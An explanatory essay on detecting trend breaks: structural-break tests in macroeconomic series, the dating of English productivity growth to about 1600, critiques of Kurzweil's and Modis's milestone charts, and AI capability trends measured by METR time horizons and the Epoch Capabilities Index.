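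Perron had fixed the dates in advance, arguing that both events came from outside the ordinary working of the economy. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews thought he had in effect chosen them by looking at the data. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash* (1992), they estimated the date for each series and applied a stricter threshold to allow for the search. To reject a random walk when the break is a one-time drop in level, the test statistic must be below about −3.8 if the date is fixed and below −4.8 if it is estimated. After also adjusting for the short length of the series, they could reject the random walk for only three: real output, output in current prices, and industrial production.

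Lumsdaine and Papell (1997), in *Multiple Trend Breaks And The Unit-Root Hypothesis*, allowed two breaks at estimated dates. They rejected the unit-root hypothesis for five series, adding real output per person and employment to the earlier rejections.

| Study | Breaks allowed | Random walk rejected, out of 13 series |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Plosser, 1982 | None | 0 |
| Perron, 1989 | One, at a fixed date | 10 |
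| Zivot and Andrews, 1992 | One, at an estimated date | 3 |
| Lumsdaine and Papell, 1997 | Two, at estimated dates | 5 |

All four rows use the same data. Only the assumptions about breaks changed, and the data alone can't show which assumptions are right.

For many of the series, both models may be compatible with the data. *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (Rudebusch 1992) fitted a random walk and a stable trend to each series and found that the two often imply very different effects of a shock, yet the tests can't tell them apart. This can happen when recovery is slow. If output closes a tenth of its gap to the trend each year, half of the gap remains after six or seven years, so a sixty-year record contains only a handful of separate recoveries.

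Perron and Timothy Vogelsang described a further weakness of the Zivot and Andrews test in 1998. The test compares a random walk without a break to a trend with one, but it tends to reject the random walk without a break even when the series is a random walk with one large break. Zivot and Andrews's result for real output is therefore evidence of a break, but weaker evidence that output otherwise returns to a stable trend.

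### False breaks in random walks

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a random walk can easily look like a series with a break. In a random walk of 100 steps with no drift, where each step is typically one unit up or down, the average level in the first half typically differs from the average in the second half by 5.8 units. Within each half, the values typically lie about 2.9 units from their own average. A test that treats the 100 values as independent would put the standard error of the difference at 0.58 units. The difference would then be ten standard errors, and two are normally enough to declare a break.

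This series has no real break in the middle. Each value starts from the last, so a walk that has wandered upward tends to stay up. Treating the values as independent makes the difference between the two halves look more significant than it is, and more data make this error worse. With 400 steps, the halves would typically seem to be twenty standard errors apart.

Economists can avoid this by testing the steps instead of the levels. The steps of a random walk are independent, so the Chow test and its searching version work properly on them, but both tests need a lot of data. If yearly growth typically varies by four percentage points around its average, a one-point change in average growth is two standard errors from zero only with 128 years of data on each side of the break. If the series has a stable trend, testing the steps also throws away information, since testing the levels would have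 revealed the break much sooner.

So the right test for a break depends on whether the series is a random walk, and the right test for a random walk depends on whether the series has a break. Casini and Perron describe newer methods that partly avoid this problem. One method runs two tests for a change in slope, one on levels and one on steps, and weights them by how closely the series resembles a random walk. These methods are more reliable when we don't know which kind of series we have, but they can't make up for the limited information in a short record.

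### More than one break

A single-break test can miss two breaks if the second undoes the first, as when growth speeds up for thirty years and then returns to its old rate. Bai and Perron's 1998 paper, *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, showed how to test for several breaks and estimate their dates. For any given number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the total squared error.

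Trying every combination of break dates quickly becomes slow. A series of 62 decades, about as long as the English record below, has 35,990 possible ways to place three breaks. But it has only 1,953 possible segments, so a computer can fit each one once and then find the best-fitting way to join them end to end. To decide how many breaks to keep, Casini and Perron recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of one or more, up to a limit that is usually five. Researchers then add breaks one at a time until the next one no longer improves the fit enough.

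Researchers using this method have to set a minimum length for each segment, so they usually can't detect a break very close to the beginning or end of the record. The precision of a date depends mostly on the size of the change and the data near it, so adding two more centuries of English wages at either end would do little to narrow down a date in the middle.

### From take-off to slower growth

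Older accounts of English growth had one obvious break. In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to 1783–1802, and estimates that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published two years later seemed to support him. In the early 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley separately revised the figures downward. The table compares Deane and Cole's figures for yearly growth in total output with those Crafts and Harley published together in 1992.

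| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 1801–1831 | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Much of the difference comes from how much weight cotton gets. Suppose cotton grows by 8% a year and everything else by 1%. If cotton makes up a quarter of output, the total grows by 2.75%. If it makes up a tenth, the total grows by 1.7%. The same growth in cotton therefore produces a much smaller break in total output when cotton has less weight.

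Growth still rises in Crafts and Harley's figures, but gradually. Between 1780 and 1831, output grew 2.3-fold on their estimates, compared with 3.8-fold on Deane and Cole's. If both series end at the same level in 1831, output in 1780 must have been about 60% higher than Deane and Cole thought. Some of the growth once attributed to the Industrial Revolution must therefore have happened before 1780.

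### Wages, plague and productivity

To find out how much earlier, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity for every decade from 1250 to 1860. They had no reliable direct measure of output for the whole period, so they used the real wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, which both have fairly good data for such a long period. The population figures for 1540 onward come from an established reconstruction, and the earlier ones come from village and manor records.

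Wages alone are a bad guide to productivity in a farming economy. When plague killed a large part of the population, the survivors had more land each, so an extra worker produced more and wages rose. When the population recovered, wages fell. In the simplest version of the model, the relationship is

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, a the logarithm of productivity, l the logarithm of the number of workers, and φ a constant. The number α measures how strongly wages fall as the population grows. If we know α, we can calculate productivity in each decade from wages and population.

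Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and attributed the whole change in wages to the fall in population. They skipped the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. This gave an α of 0.70, which means that halving the population would raise wages by about 62% if productivity stayed the same. They got similar results with a method that uses all the data and models how population responds to income.

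Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and wages rose a lot. By 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels, so productivity could hardly have changed. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which can't happen in this model unless productivity is growing.

Bouscasse and colleagues also avoided the false breaks described above. Their model treats productivity as a random walk, which can wander for decades by chance, and allows two changes in the average size of the steps. They fixed one change at 1810, for the Industrial Revolution, as in a Chow test. They searched every decade from 1550 to 1800 for the other, and the most likely date was 1600.

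### How firm is 1600?

The date is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests when it states without qualification that productivity growth began in 1600. In the simple model, there is a 59% probability that the break came before 1640, and so before the English Civil War, and a 73% probability that it came before 1680, and so before the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

These probabilities also depend on where the search began. The method assumes that there was a break in one of the 26 decades and at first treats each decade as equally likely. Thirteen of them come before 1680, so the probability of a break before then started at 50%. The data raised it to 73%, which is modest evidence. Bouscasse and colleagues report that all their fuller models strongly favour 1600. But the method can't find that growth began before 1550 or built up gradually over two centuries, because it doesn't allow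 for either.

Random fluctuations explain much of the uncertainty about when growth began. In the simple model, productivity grew by about 4% a decade after 1600, but temporary disturbances such as bad harvests and measurement errors typically moved it by 4 or 5% in either direction, so one decade's growth was no larger than a typical disturbance.

The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also consistent with slow growth, since the model's range is −1% to 1% a decade. Michael Kremer's population figures, used in the debate over world output, imply that productivity grew 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500. At that rate, productivity would have risen 15% over the 350 years before 1600, which is too little for these data to rule out.

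### The second break depends on the model

The growth rates are more sensitive than the date. The table shows average productivity growth per decade in three versions of the model.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Adds capital and population dynamics | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also lets the importance of land fall after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

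Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Productivity takes about 350 years to double at 2% growth a decade and about 140 at 5%. At 19%, it would take less than 40.

The versions differ so much after 1810 because England's population more than tripled, from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If α had stayed at 0.70 and productivity had not changed, wages would have fallen by more than half. They rose instead, so the simple model can explain them only with an enormous increase in productivity. In the preferred version, coal and steam engines made the economy less dependent on land, because energy no longer had to come from plants. Extra workers therefore depressed wages less, and a smaller increase in productivity is enough to explain the rise in wages.

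The size of the second break therefore depends on whether we count the escape from land as productivity growth or as a separate change. In the preferred version, the likely ranges for the two periods (1 to 4% and 3 to 8%) overlap, so the evidence that productivity growth itself sped up is not overwhelming. Estimates of the second break also differed between earlier drafts. The 2021 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Bouscasse and colleagues' March 2023 draft gave 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% afterwards, with the starting date still 1600.

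Coal may also account for some of the productivity growth that Bouscasse and colleagues find after 1600. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and half of it in 1700. Their model holds the importance of land constant until the 1760s, partly because the figures for capital begin only then. If coal was already reducing the need for land in the seventeenth century, the model would count that effect as productivity growth. It separates the two only after 1760.

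The choice of dates can easily hide a break in the coal figures. Coal use grew by 1.8% a year from 1560 to 1700 and by 2.0% a year from 1700 to 1850, which looks like steady exponential growth. But splitting the second period at 1750 and 1800 reveals an acceleration, from 1.0% a year in 1700–1750 to 2.2% in 1750–1800 and 2.9% in 1800–1850.

### Rival estimates

Gregory Clark, whose wage data Bouscasse and colleagues used, had estimated productivity from wages, rents and the return on capital. In his series, England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues put productivity 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They traced part of the difference to an error in Clark's 2010 series, which created a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Clark's result is also hard to reconcile with the economic historian Robert Allen's estimate that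 farm productivity rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850.

Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues present a more serious challenge in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They estimated the output of farms, industries and services directly, and concluded that output per person grew an average of 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1700. That would put the start of growth more than three centuries before 1600.

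But most of the rise came during the plagues of the fourteenth century and the second half of the seventeenth century, with little change in between. Productivity growth is not needed to explain the rise during the plagues, because fewer people were sharing the same land. The later rise fits a seventeenth-century break quite well, as does the earlier of Philippon's two breaks in British income per person.

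The two accounts still differ on the period from 1450 to 1600. As the population recovered, wages fell back towards their old level, but Broadberry and colleagues' output per person did not. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked many fewer days a year after the Black Death and gradually returned to the old number by the early seventeenth century. This can explain part of the difference, because working more days could keep annual output up while daily wages fell. But daily wages and working days were about the same in 1600 as in 1300, so working time doesn't explain why output per person was higher in 1600.

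When Bouscasse and colleagues included Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, their estimates of growth rose to 3% a decade after 1600 and 6% a decade after 1810, but the date of the first break stayed the same. Using Broadberry and colleagues' population figures instead of Clark's gave similar results. All of their checks still rely on the assumption that employers paid workers what an extra worker produced. Many medieval workers weren't free to bargain, and if wages rose because workers became freer, the model would count the rise as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that this error should be small because workers became freer slowly.

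### From a date to a cause

Dating the start of growth can rule out some causes. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for growth by giving Parliament and the courts more power over the Crown, which made property secure. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, so the new institutions can't have started growth, though they may have helped it continue. Their estimates also show no sudden change after the revolution, when productivity grew by 4.5% a decade, compared with 4.2% from 1640 to 1680.

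We can't identify the cause from the date of the break, because too many other things changed at about the same time. Henry VIII had seized the monasteries' land and sold much of it. Printing had made books cheaper, and more people could read. Skilled refugees were arriving from the continent, overseas trade was growing, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Robert Allen emphasizes small farmers who had gained secure rights to their land and so had a reason to improve it. Some of these changes took a century or more, so they have no sharp date to compare with 1600. The estimated date of the break could also easily be several decades off, so even a perfect match in timing would be weak evidence.

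The start of growth also didn't guarantee that it would continue. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, faster productivity growth raises wages, higher wages increase the population, and more people on the same land push wages down again. If land had stayed as important as it was before industry, productivity growth of 3% a decade would have raised wages only until they had doubled. Bouscasse and colleagues think this may explain why earlier periods of prosperity, such as those in ancient Rome and Song China, faded.

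Wages could rise much further once land became less important to production. If productivity grew 6% a decade, wages would eventually rise about fourfold with land as important as it was before industrialization, but about 18-fold with land only as important as it was in 1860. On these estimates, productivity growth began around 1600, but the fall in land's importance that let wages keep rising far beyond their old limits came after 1760.

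## Kurzweil's chart of accelerating milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil used the best-known chart of accelerating history to argue that technology is changing ever faster and by about 2045 will change faster than ordinary humans can follow. He calls that point the Singularity. The chart is based only on a list of events, whereas economists who date the start of English growth can use wages recorded at the time.

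### What the chart plots

The chart runs from the origin of life to the personal computer, with about twenty events in between, such as the first mammals, spoken language, agriculture, printing and the telephone. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Complex cells came two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

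Kurzweil sees "continual acceleration" in this line, but his forecasts assume a different kind of acceleration. He estimates that the rate of major innovation is now doubling every decade. If it had always done so, a gap of 14 years between milestones in the 1970s would imply a gap of more than 14,000 years in the 1870s, but less than a century separated the telephone from the computer. Kurzweil explains this by saying that the doubling time used to be longer.

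On the chart, the gap between one milestone and the next is about half the time from the earlier one to the present, for both the origin of life and the personal computer. The line therefore implies that the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically, as world output does in Roodman's curve, and reaches infinity on the date the chart was drawn.

### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off and, like Foster, thinks a new one with a higher limit then takes over. He adds that the successor arrives in time to keep the overall trend exponential or faster, and he supports this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) with the history of computing.

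He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. They used five successive technologies:

1. electromechanical calculators, as in the 1890 US census
2. relays, as in the machines that broke German codes
3. vacuum tubes
4. separate transistors
5. integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes

Computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow.

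Flattening curves can add up to steady growth. Suppose each technology has a limit 100 times higher than the last and takes over ten years later. Overall performance then grows by about 58% a year. If each successor takes twenty years to arrive, growth falls to 26% a year, with a long flat stretch in every cycle. The trend therefore depends on when successors arrive, which the S-curves themselves don't determine.

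Kurzweil attributes the growth in computing speed to feedback, because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and better computers attract more money. This is a plausible reason for fast growth, and the growth has continued through four changes of technology, which is a respectable record. Computing speed has a unit, so anyone can check whether the fifth technology outperformed the fourth, but there is no unit for comparing how much agriculture and the telephone each added to the milestone chart's trend.

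### How a list-maker can produce the line

Suppose two writers, one in 1500 and one in 2000, each list four important events, from about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years before their own time.

| Years before the writer | Date for a writer in 1500 | Date for a writer in 2000 | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 8500 BC | about 8000 BC | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1000 | 900 |
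| 100 | 1400 | 1900 | 90 |
| 10 | 1490 | 1990 | |

Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, so the points fall on a straight line. The two lists share no events, yet they produce the same chart, and each writer appears to live just before an explosion of change.

The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection on his site, The Technium, arguing that the singularity on such a graph will always be "just about now", whenever someone draws it. He overstates the point slightly, because evenly spaced events would give a flat row of points. The straight line appears only if the gaps between listed events grow in proportion to how long ago the events happened.

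Ordinary forgetting could produce this pattern. Suppose one notable event happens every year, and the chance that a list includes an event from T years ago is 1/T. The list will then have, on average, about 2.3 entries from each of three periods: 10 to 100 years ago, 100 to 1,000 years ago, and 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. A chart of the list will slope downward like Kurzweil's, although the pace of events never changed.

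The biologist PZ Myers criticized the older half of the chart. He pointed out that if the main divisions of the animal kingdom count as milestones on the way to humans, one can find similar divisions on the way to cows, so cows passed as many milestones as we did for the first few billion years. Kurzweil's labels include "Class Mammalia", "Superfamily Hominoidea", "Family Hominidae" and "Genus Homo", which are progressively narrower groups containing our own species. Each group arose more recently than the broader one containing it, so any living species would have a similar list.

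Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI but raised a different problem with his chart. The line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. Extended to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

Kurzweil replied by email that a line on this kind of chart can't be extended into the future, because the logarithmic axis measures time before the present. He said the chart's only purpose was to show that change had accelerated in the past. This is a fair answer, but it means the chart is no evidence for 2045 or any other date, so Kurzweil has to get his dates from measured trends such as computing speed.

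### Fifteen lists

Kurzweil had anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He says in his book that the line doesn't depend on his choice of events, and he presents a second chart that combines fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points form a thicker band with the same slope.

Combining lists cancels out the quirks of individual authors but not a bias they all share. These authors were all humans who lived in the late twentieth century and mostly wanted to explain how the world came to be as it is now.

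The lists are also less independent than they look. Theodore Modis, the physicist who fitted S-curves to Nobel prizes and company revenues, assembled all fifteen. He collected twelve from other people, wrote two himself, and learned of the last from a reviewer. He also supplied exact dates for several of the lists. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) prints the raw data, so readers can check more closely how well the lists agree.

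- **Sources:** two of the lists come from the same book, a volume from a 1991 symposium in Los Angeles.
- **Dates:** the lists put the control of fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, but on an axis covering about ten powers of ten, this nearly sixfold disagreement takes up less than a tenth of the width.
- **The twentieth century:** of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's reaches it, so the steep recent end of the line depends largely on Modis's own choices.

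Sagan's list shows the effect of following a different rule. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a second represents roughly 475 years, and gave about one entry for each of the final seconds. His entries from 4,800 years ago to the present are all 400 or 500 years apart. They form a flat row on Kurzweil's kind of chart because Sagan spaced them to fit the calendar.

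In another of the lists, by the physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk, the milestones get further apart for almost three billion years. The solar system's parent cloud, its collapse and the formation of the planets come at intervals of 100 million years. The gaps then grow to 300 million, 400 million, 900 million and a billion years, with milestones that include the oldest rocks, the first life and an oxygen-rich atmosphere. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also describes cosmic evolution as slowing for a few billion years early in the universe's history. Some of this slowdown is hidden in Modis's own list because it treats the Big Bang, the first protons and the first atoms as one event, although atoms took hundreds of thousands of years to form.

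### The same data with a peak

Three years before Kurzweil's book, Modis had used these lists to argue that change was about to slow down. He grouped 302 dates from thirteen lists into clusters and treated each cluster as one milestone. This gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

To measure them, he borrowed the idea of stasis from Eldredge and Gould. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added, multiplied by the time the world then stayed unchanged until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, so that

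added complexity = I / (years to the next milestone)

where I is the same for every milestone. With I set to 1, a milestone followed by a 45-year gap adds 1/45, or 0.022. Modis's complexity is simply Kurzweil's vertical axis turned upside down, so it measures nothing beyond the spacing of the list. It also makes a milestone's complexity depend on what happens later. When Modis eventually decided that the next milestone had come ten years earlier than he had forecast, the complexity of the Internet went up.

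He plotted these values against the milestones' numbers, from 1 to 27, because on a calendar axis almost everything would crowd into the last few centuries. The 28th milestone had no value yet, since nobody knew when the 29th would come. He then fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly growth of a logistic. The bell curve fitted better, with its peak at milestone 27.89, or about 1990.

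The evidence for the bell-shaped curve was weak. Modis calculated that data this far from the curve would turn up about 30% of the time if the exponential were right and about 70% of the time if the bell were right, so neither could be ruled out. The two curves differ noticeably only at the last data point, the 45 years between the 1950 cluster (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and the Internet. The exponential gives 29 years for that interval.

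One extra event would nearly close that difference. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer, fourteen years before the Web. If Modis had included it too, his 45-year gap would have become two gaps of 31 and 14 years, close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential curve gives.

The date of the peak has a problem too. Modis also tried his method on Richard Coren's list of thirteen "critical transitions" and repeated it in 2025 on a revised list of his own. The table gives all three peaks as calendar dates, converted in the same way.

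| List | Number of gaps fitted | Peak at milestone | Date of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, 2002 | 27 | 27.89 | about 1990 |
| Coren | 12 | 12.83 | about 1860 |
| Modis, 2025 | 13 | 13.71 | about 2015 |

Every fitted peak lies just past the last data point, less than one milestone into the future. Modis considered 1860 and 1990 to be in very good agreement. But S-curves fitted to unfinished growth tend to put the peak just past the data wherever the true peak is, as in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic. Modis's own estimate of the peak moved about 25 years later over a span of 23 years.

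He also has a theoretical reason to expect a peak. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in 2022), he compares history to cream mixing into coffee. The cup is simple to describe before and after mixing, but complicated in between. But the cup is a closed system, while the Earth constantly receives energy from the sun. Even if complexity must eventually fall, the analogy can't show that it is peaking now. The 2002 paper used the curve's symmetry to conclude that the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years, but 28 milestones are weak evidence for that.

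### The forecasts in December 2026

Modis forecasts a milestone by reading its complexity off the curve and converting it back into a time gap between milestones. The table gives his dates for the milestones that follow the Internet, except in the last row, where they follow AI.

| Forecast | Curve | Dates of coming milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bell-shaped | 2038, 2083, 2152 |
| 2002 | Exponential | All before 2026 |
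| 2022 | Bell-shaped | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| 2022 | Exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| 2025 | Bell-shaped | 2050–2052, 2085–2092, 2142–2163 |

The dates Modis gave in 2022 come from the same curves as those he gave in 2002. They are about five years earlier because he counted from the Internet milestone in 1995 instead of from 2000.

The exponential forecast has failed. It implied an endless series of milestones, with each gap 47% as long as the one before, and all of them should have happened by now. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2020), an update that reused his earlier title, reported that the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. In 2022 Modis counted five missing milestones. He took this as evidence against the Singularity, but it is evidence only against extending the trend line, and Kurzweil had already rejected that extrapolation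 in 2005.

Modis was also judging his own forecast, without fixed criteria. Someone else might have counted the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines as three milestones between 2007 and 2020.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dates it to 2023, ten years before the bell-shaped curve's 2033. The gap between the Internet and AI was therefore 28 years, compared with 38 on the bell-shaped curve and 13 on the exponential. The bell-shaped curve came closer, but change was faster than it predicted. The result also depends on how AI is dated. Modis dates milestones by when society began to feel their effects. Dating AI from the 2012 breakthroughs in image recognition would give a gap of 17 years, which is closer to the exponential.

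Modis limited the 2025 study to human history, using 14 milestones that begin with the domestication of fire. He drew on Sagan's list, one from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, one he had made with a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A language model will probably repeat the bias toward recent events in the human writing it was trained on.

Modis concludes that complexity has peaked and is about to decline, but his data don't show a decline. From the Renaissance onward, the gaps in the revised list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap in the list is longer than the one before it. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) repeats the fit and the forecast of a new cluster around 2050, perhaps in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The next gap would then be about 27 years, almost the same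 as the last. The first clearly longer gap would end in the 2080s at the earliest, so the forecast of longer gaps can't be confirmed for decades. It could fail much sooner, if another milestone as important as AI came in the 2030s.

In a 2012 book chapter, Modis acknowledged that people remember fewer events from the distant past, and that this alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. In 2025 he answered that society doesn't forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for people to have forgotten any.

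This deals with forgetting, but not with how people group events. Modis's milestone for modern physics combines 19 entries, including electricity, the car, the aeroplane and the First World War, while the Internet and AI are separate milestones 28 years apart. A historian in 2300 might combine those two under one heading, as we now do with the steam engine and the Enlightenment. If the forecasts depend on six milestones, they depend on the five gaps between them, and Modis fits a curve with three adjustable numbers to those gaps.

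### What would count as evidence of acceleration

Most of this criticism is about the list, and change may still have sped up. The doubling time of world output fell from thousands of years to decades, and measuring it doesn't require choosing milestones. Comparing equal intervals also suggests acceleration, since almost anyone would find more new technology in the last thousand years than in the thousand years after farming began. Kurzweil's chart is consistent with acceleration, but it would look much the same if the pace had risen only once, or if older events had dropped out of the lists.

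Old lists could help separate these explanations. If encyclopaedias from 1800 and 1900 also show gaps that shrink toward their own publication dates, and later authors drop most of the entries that were recent at the time, then much of the slope comes from when the author was writing. If later authors keep nearly all of those entries, the acceleration is more likely to be real. Neither Kurzweil nor Modis ran this test, and most of the lists they used date from the last decades of the twentieth century.

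## AI capability since 2019: exponential, S-curve or new regime

Kurzweil's milestones have no unit, so nobody can check whether one was bigger than another. But AI researchers can compare successive models by giving them the same tests and plotting the scores. Two series of this kind dominate the argument over whether AI progress is steady, slowing or speeding up.

### Time horizons and the Epoch index

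METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it. METR collected tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark right or wrong, and paid skilled people to do them against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if no usable times exist. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to its results:

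ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. It measures how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish them faster than people do.

GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The time horizon therefore rose more than 20,000-fold in seven years, doubling every six months on average. METR's original paper, from March 2025, estimated a doubling time of seven months. Estimates based on models since 2024 are about four months.

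In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, warning that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran a later model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on its ability, though it judged the model roughly on trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version of the time-horizon chart on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI,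 its staff found none of the designs useful.

The other series, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best. A week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. In September Epoch had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, and the new record was above that trend.

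The two series can look different even when they describe the same progress. A fixed gain on the index multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor. In METR's formula, each doubling of the time horizon h also multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a fixed factor. A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to an exponential rise in time horizons.

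### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every step right, and its mistakes are independent. If its accuracy per step is 80%, it completes the task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% accuracy, it completes the task 60% of the time. Each row of the table below has half the error rate of the row above it.

| Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
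|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 78% | 27 |
| 98.75% | 88% | 55 |

A 15-point rise in accuracy per step takes a model from nearly useless to fairly reliable on ten-step tasks. In the last column, each halving of the error rate doubles the task length. The same models' accuracy is levelling off toward 100%, as at the top of an S-curve, while their task length grows exponentially. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the arithmetic is less exact for them.

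In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described dozens of "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. In some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply. Researchers argued about the finding in 2022 and 2023. It worried people who wanted to forecast what larger models would do, because tests on small models would not reveal these abilities in advance.

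Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they scored the same answers by how close they came to the right one, ability rose smoothly with model size. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing this kind of rule.

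Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they doubted that it explained every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University found some support for this doubt when they compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance level until prediction improved past a certain point, then rose, even with a smooth scoring rule. So many of the jumps of 2022 were artefacts of the scoring, but probably not all of them.

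A jump in an all-or-nothing score can also matter in itself. A program that works 60% of the time is useful in ways that one working 11% of the time is not, even if the accuracy of the model that wrote it improved smoothly. The time horizon avoids such jumps by measuring how long a task a model can complete at a fixed success rate, so gains that would all appear at once on ten-step tasks are spread over tasks of many lengths.

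### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined score on mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a line that could bend once, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the first was OpenAI's o1, from September 2024. The other five curves all get steeper with time, and the most extreme is a hyperbola.

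Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the typical error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This penalizes flexible curves that fit the past well but forecast badly. Labs now release models more often, which alone can look like faster progress, so Epoch also repeated the analysis with several ways of counting releases.

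On three of the four measures, the two separate lines did best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line did best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their training on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

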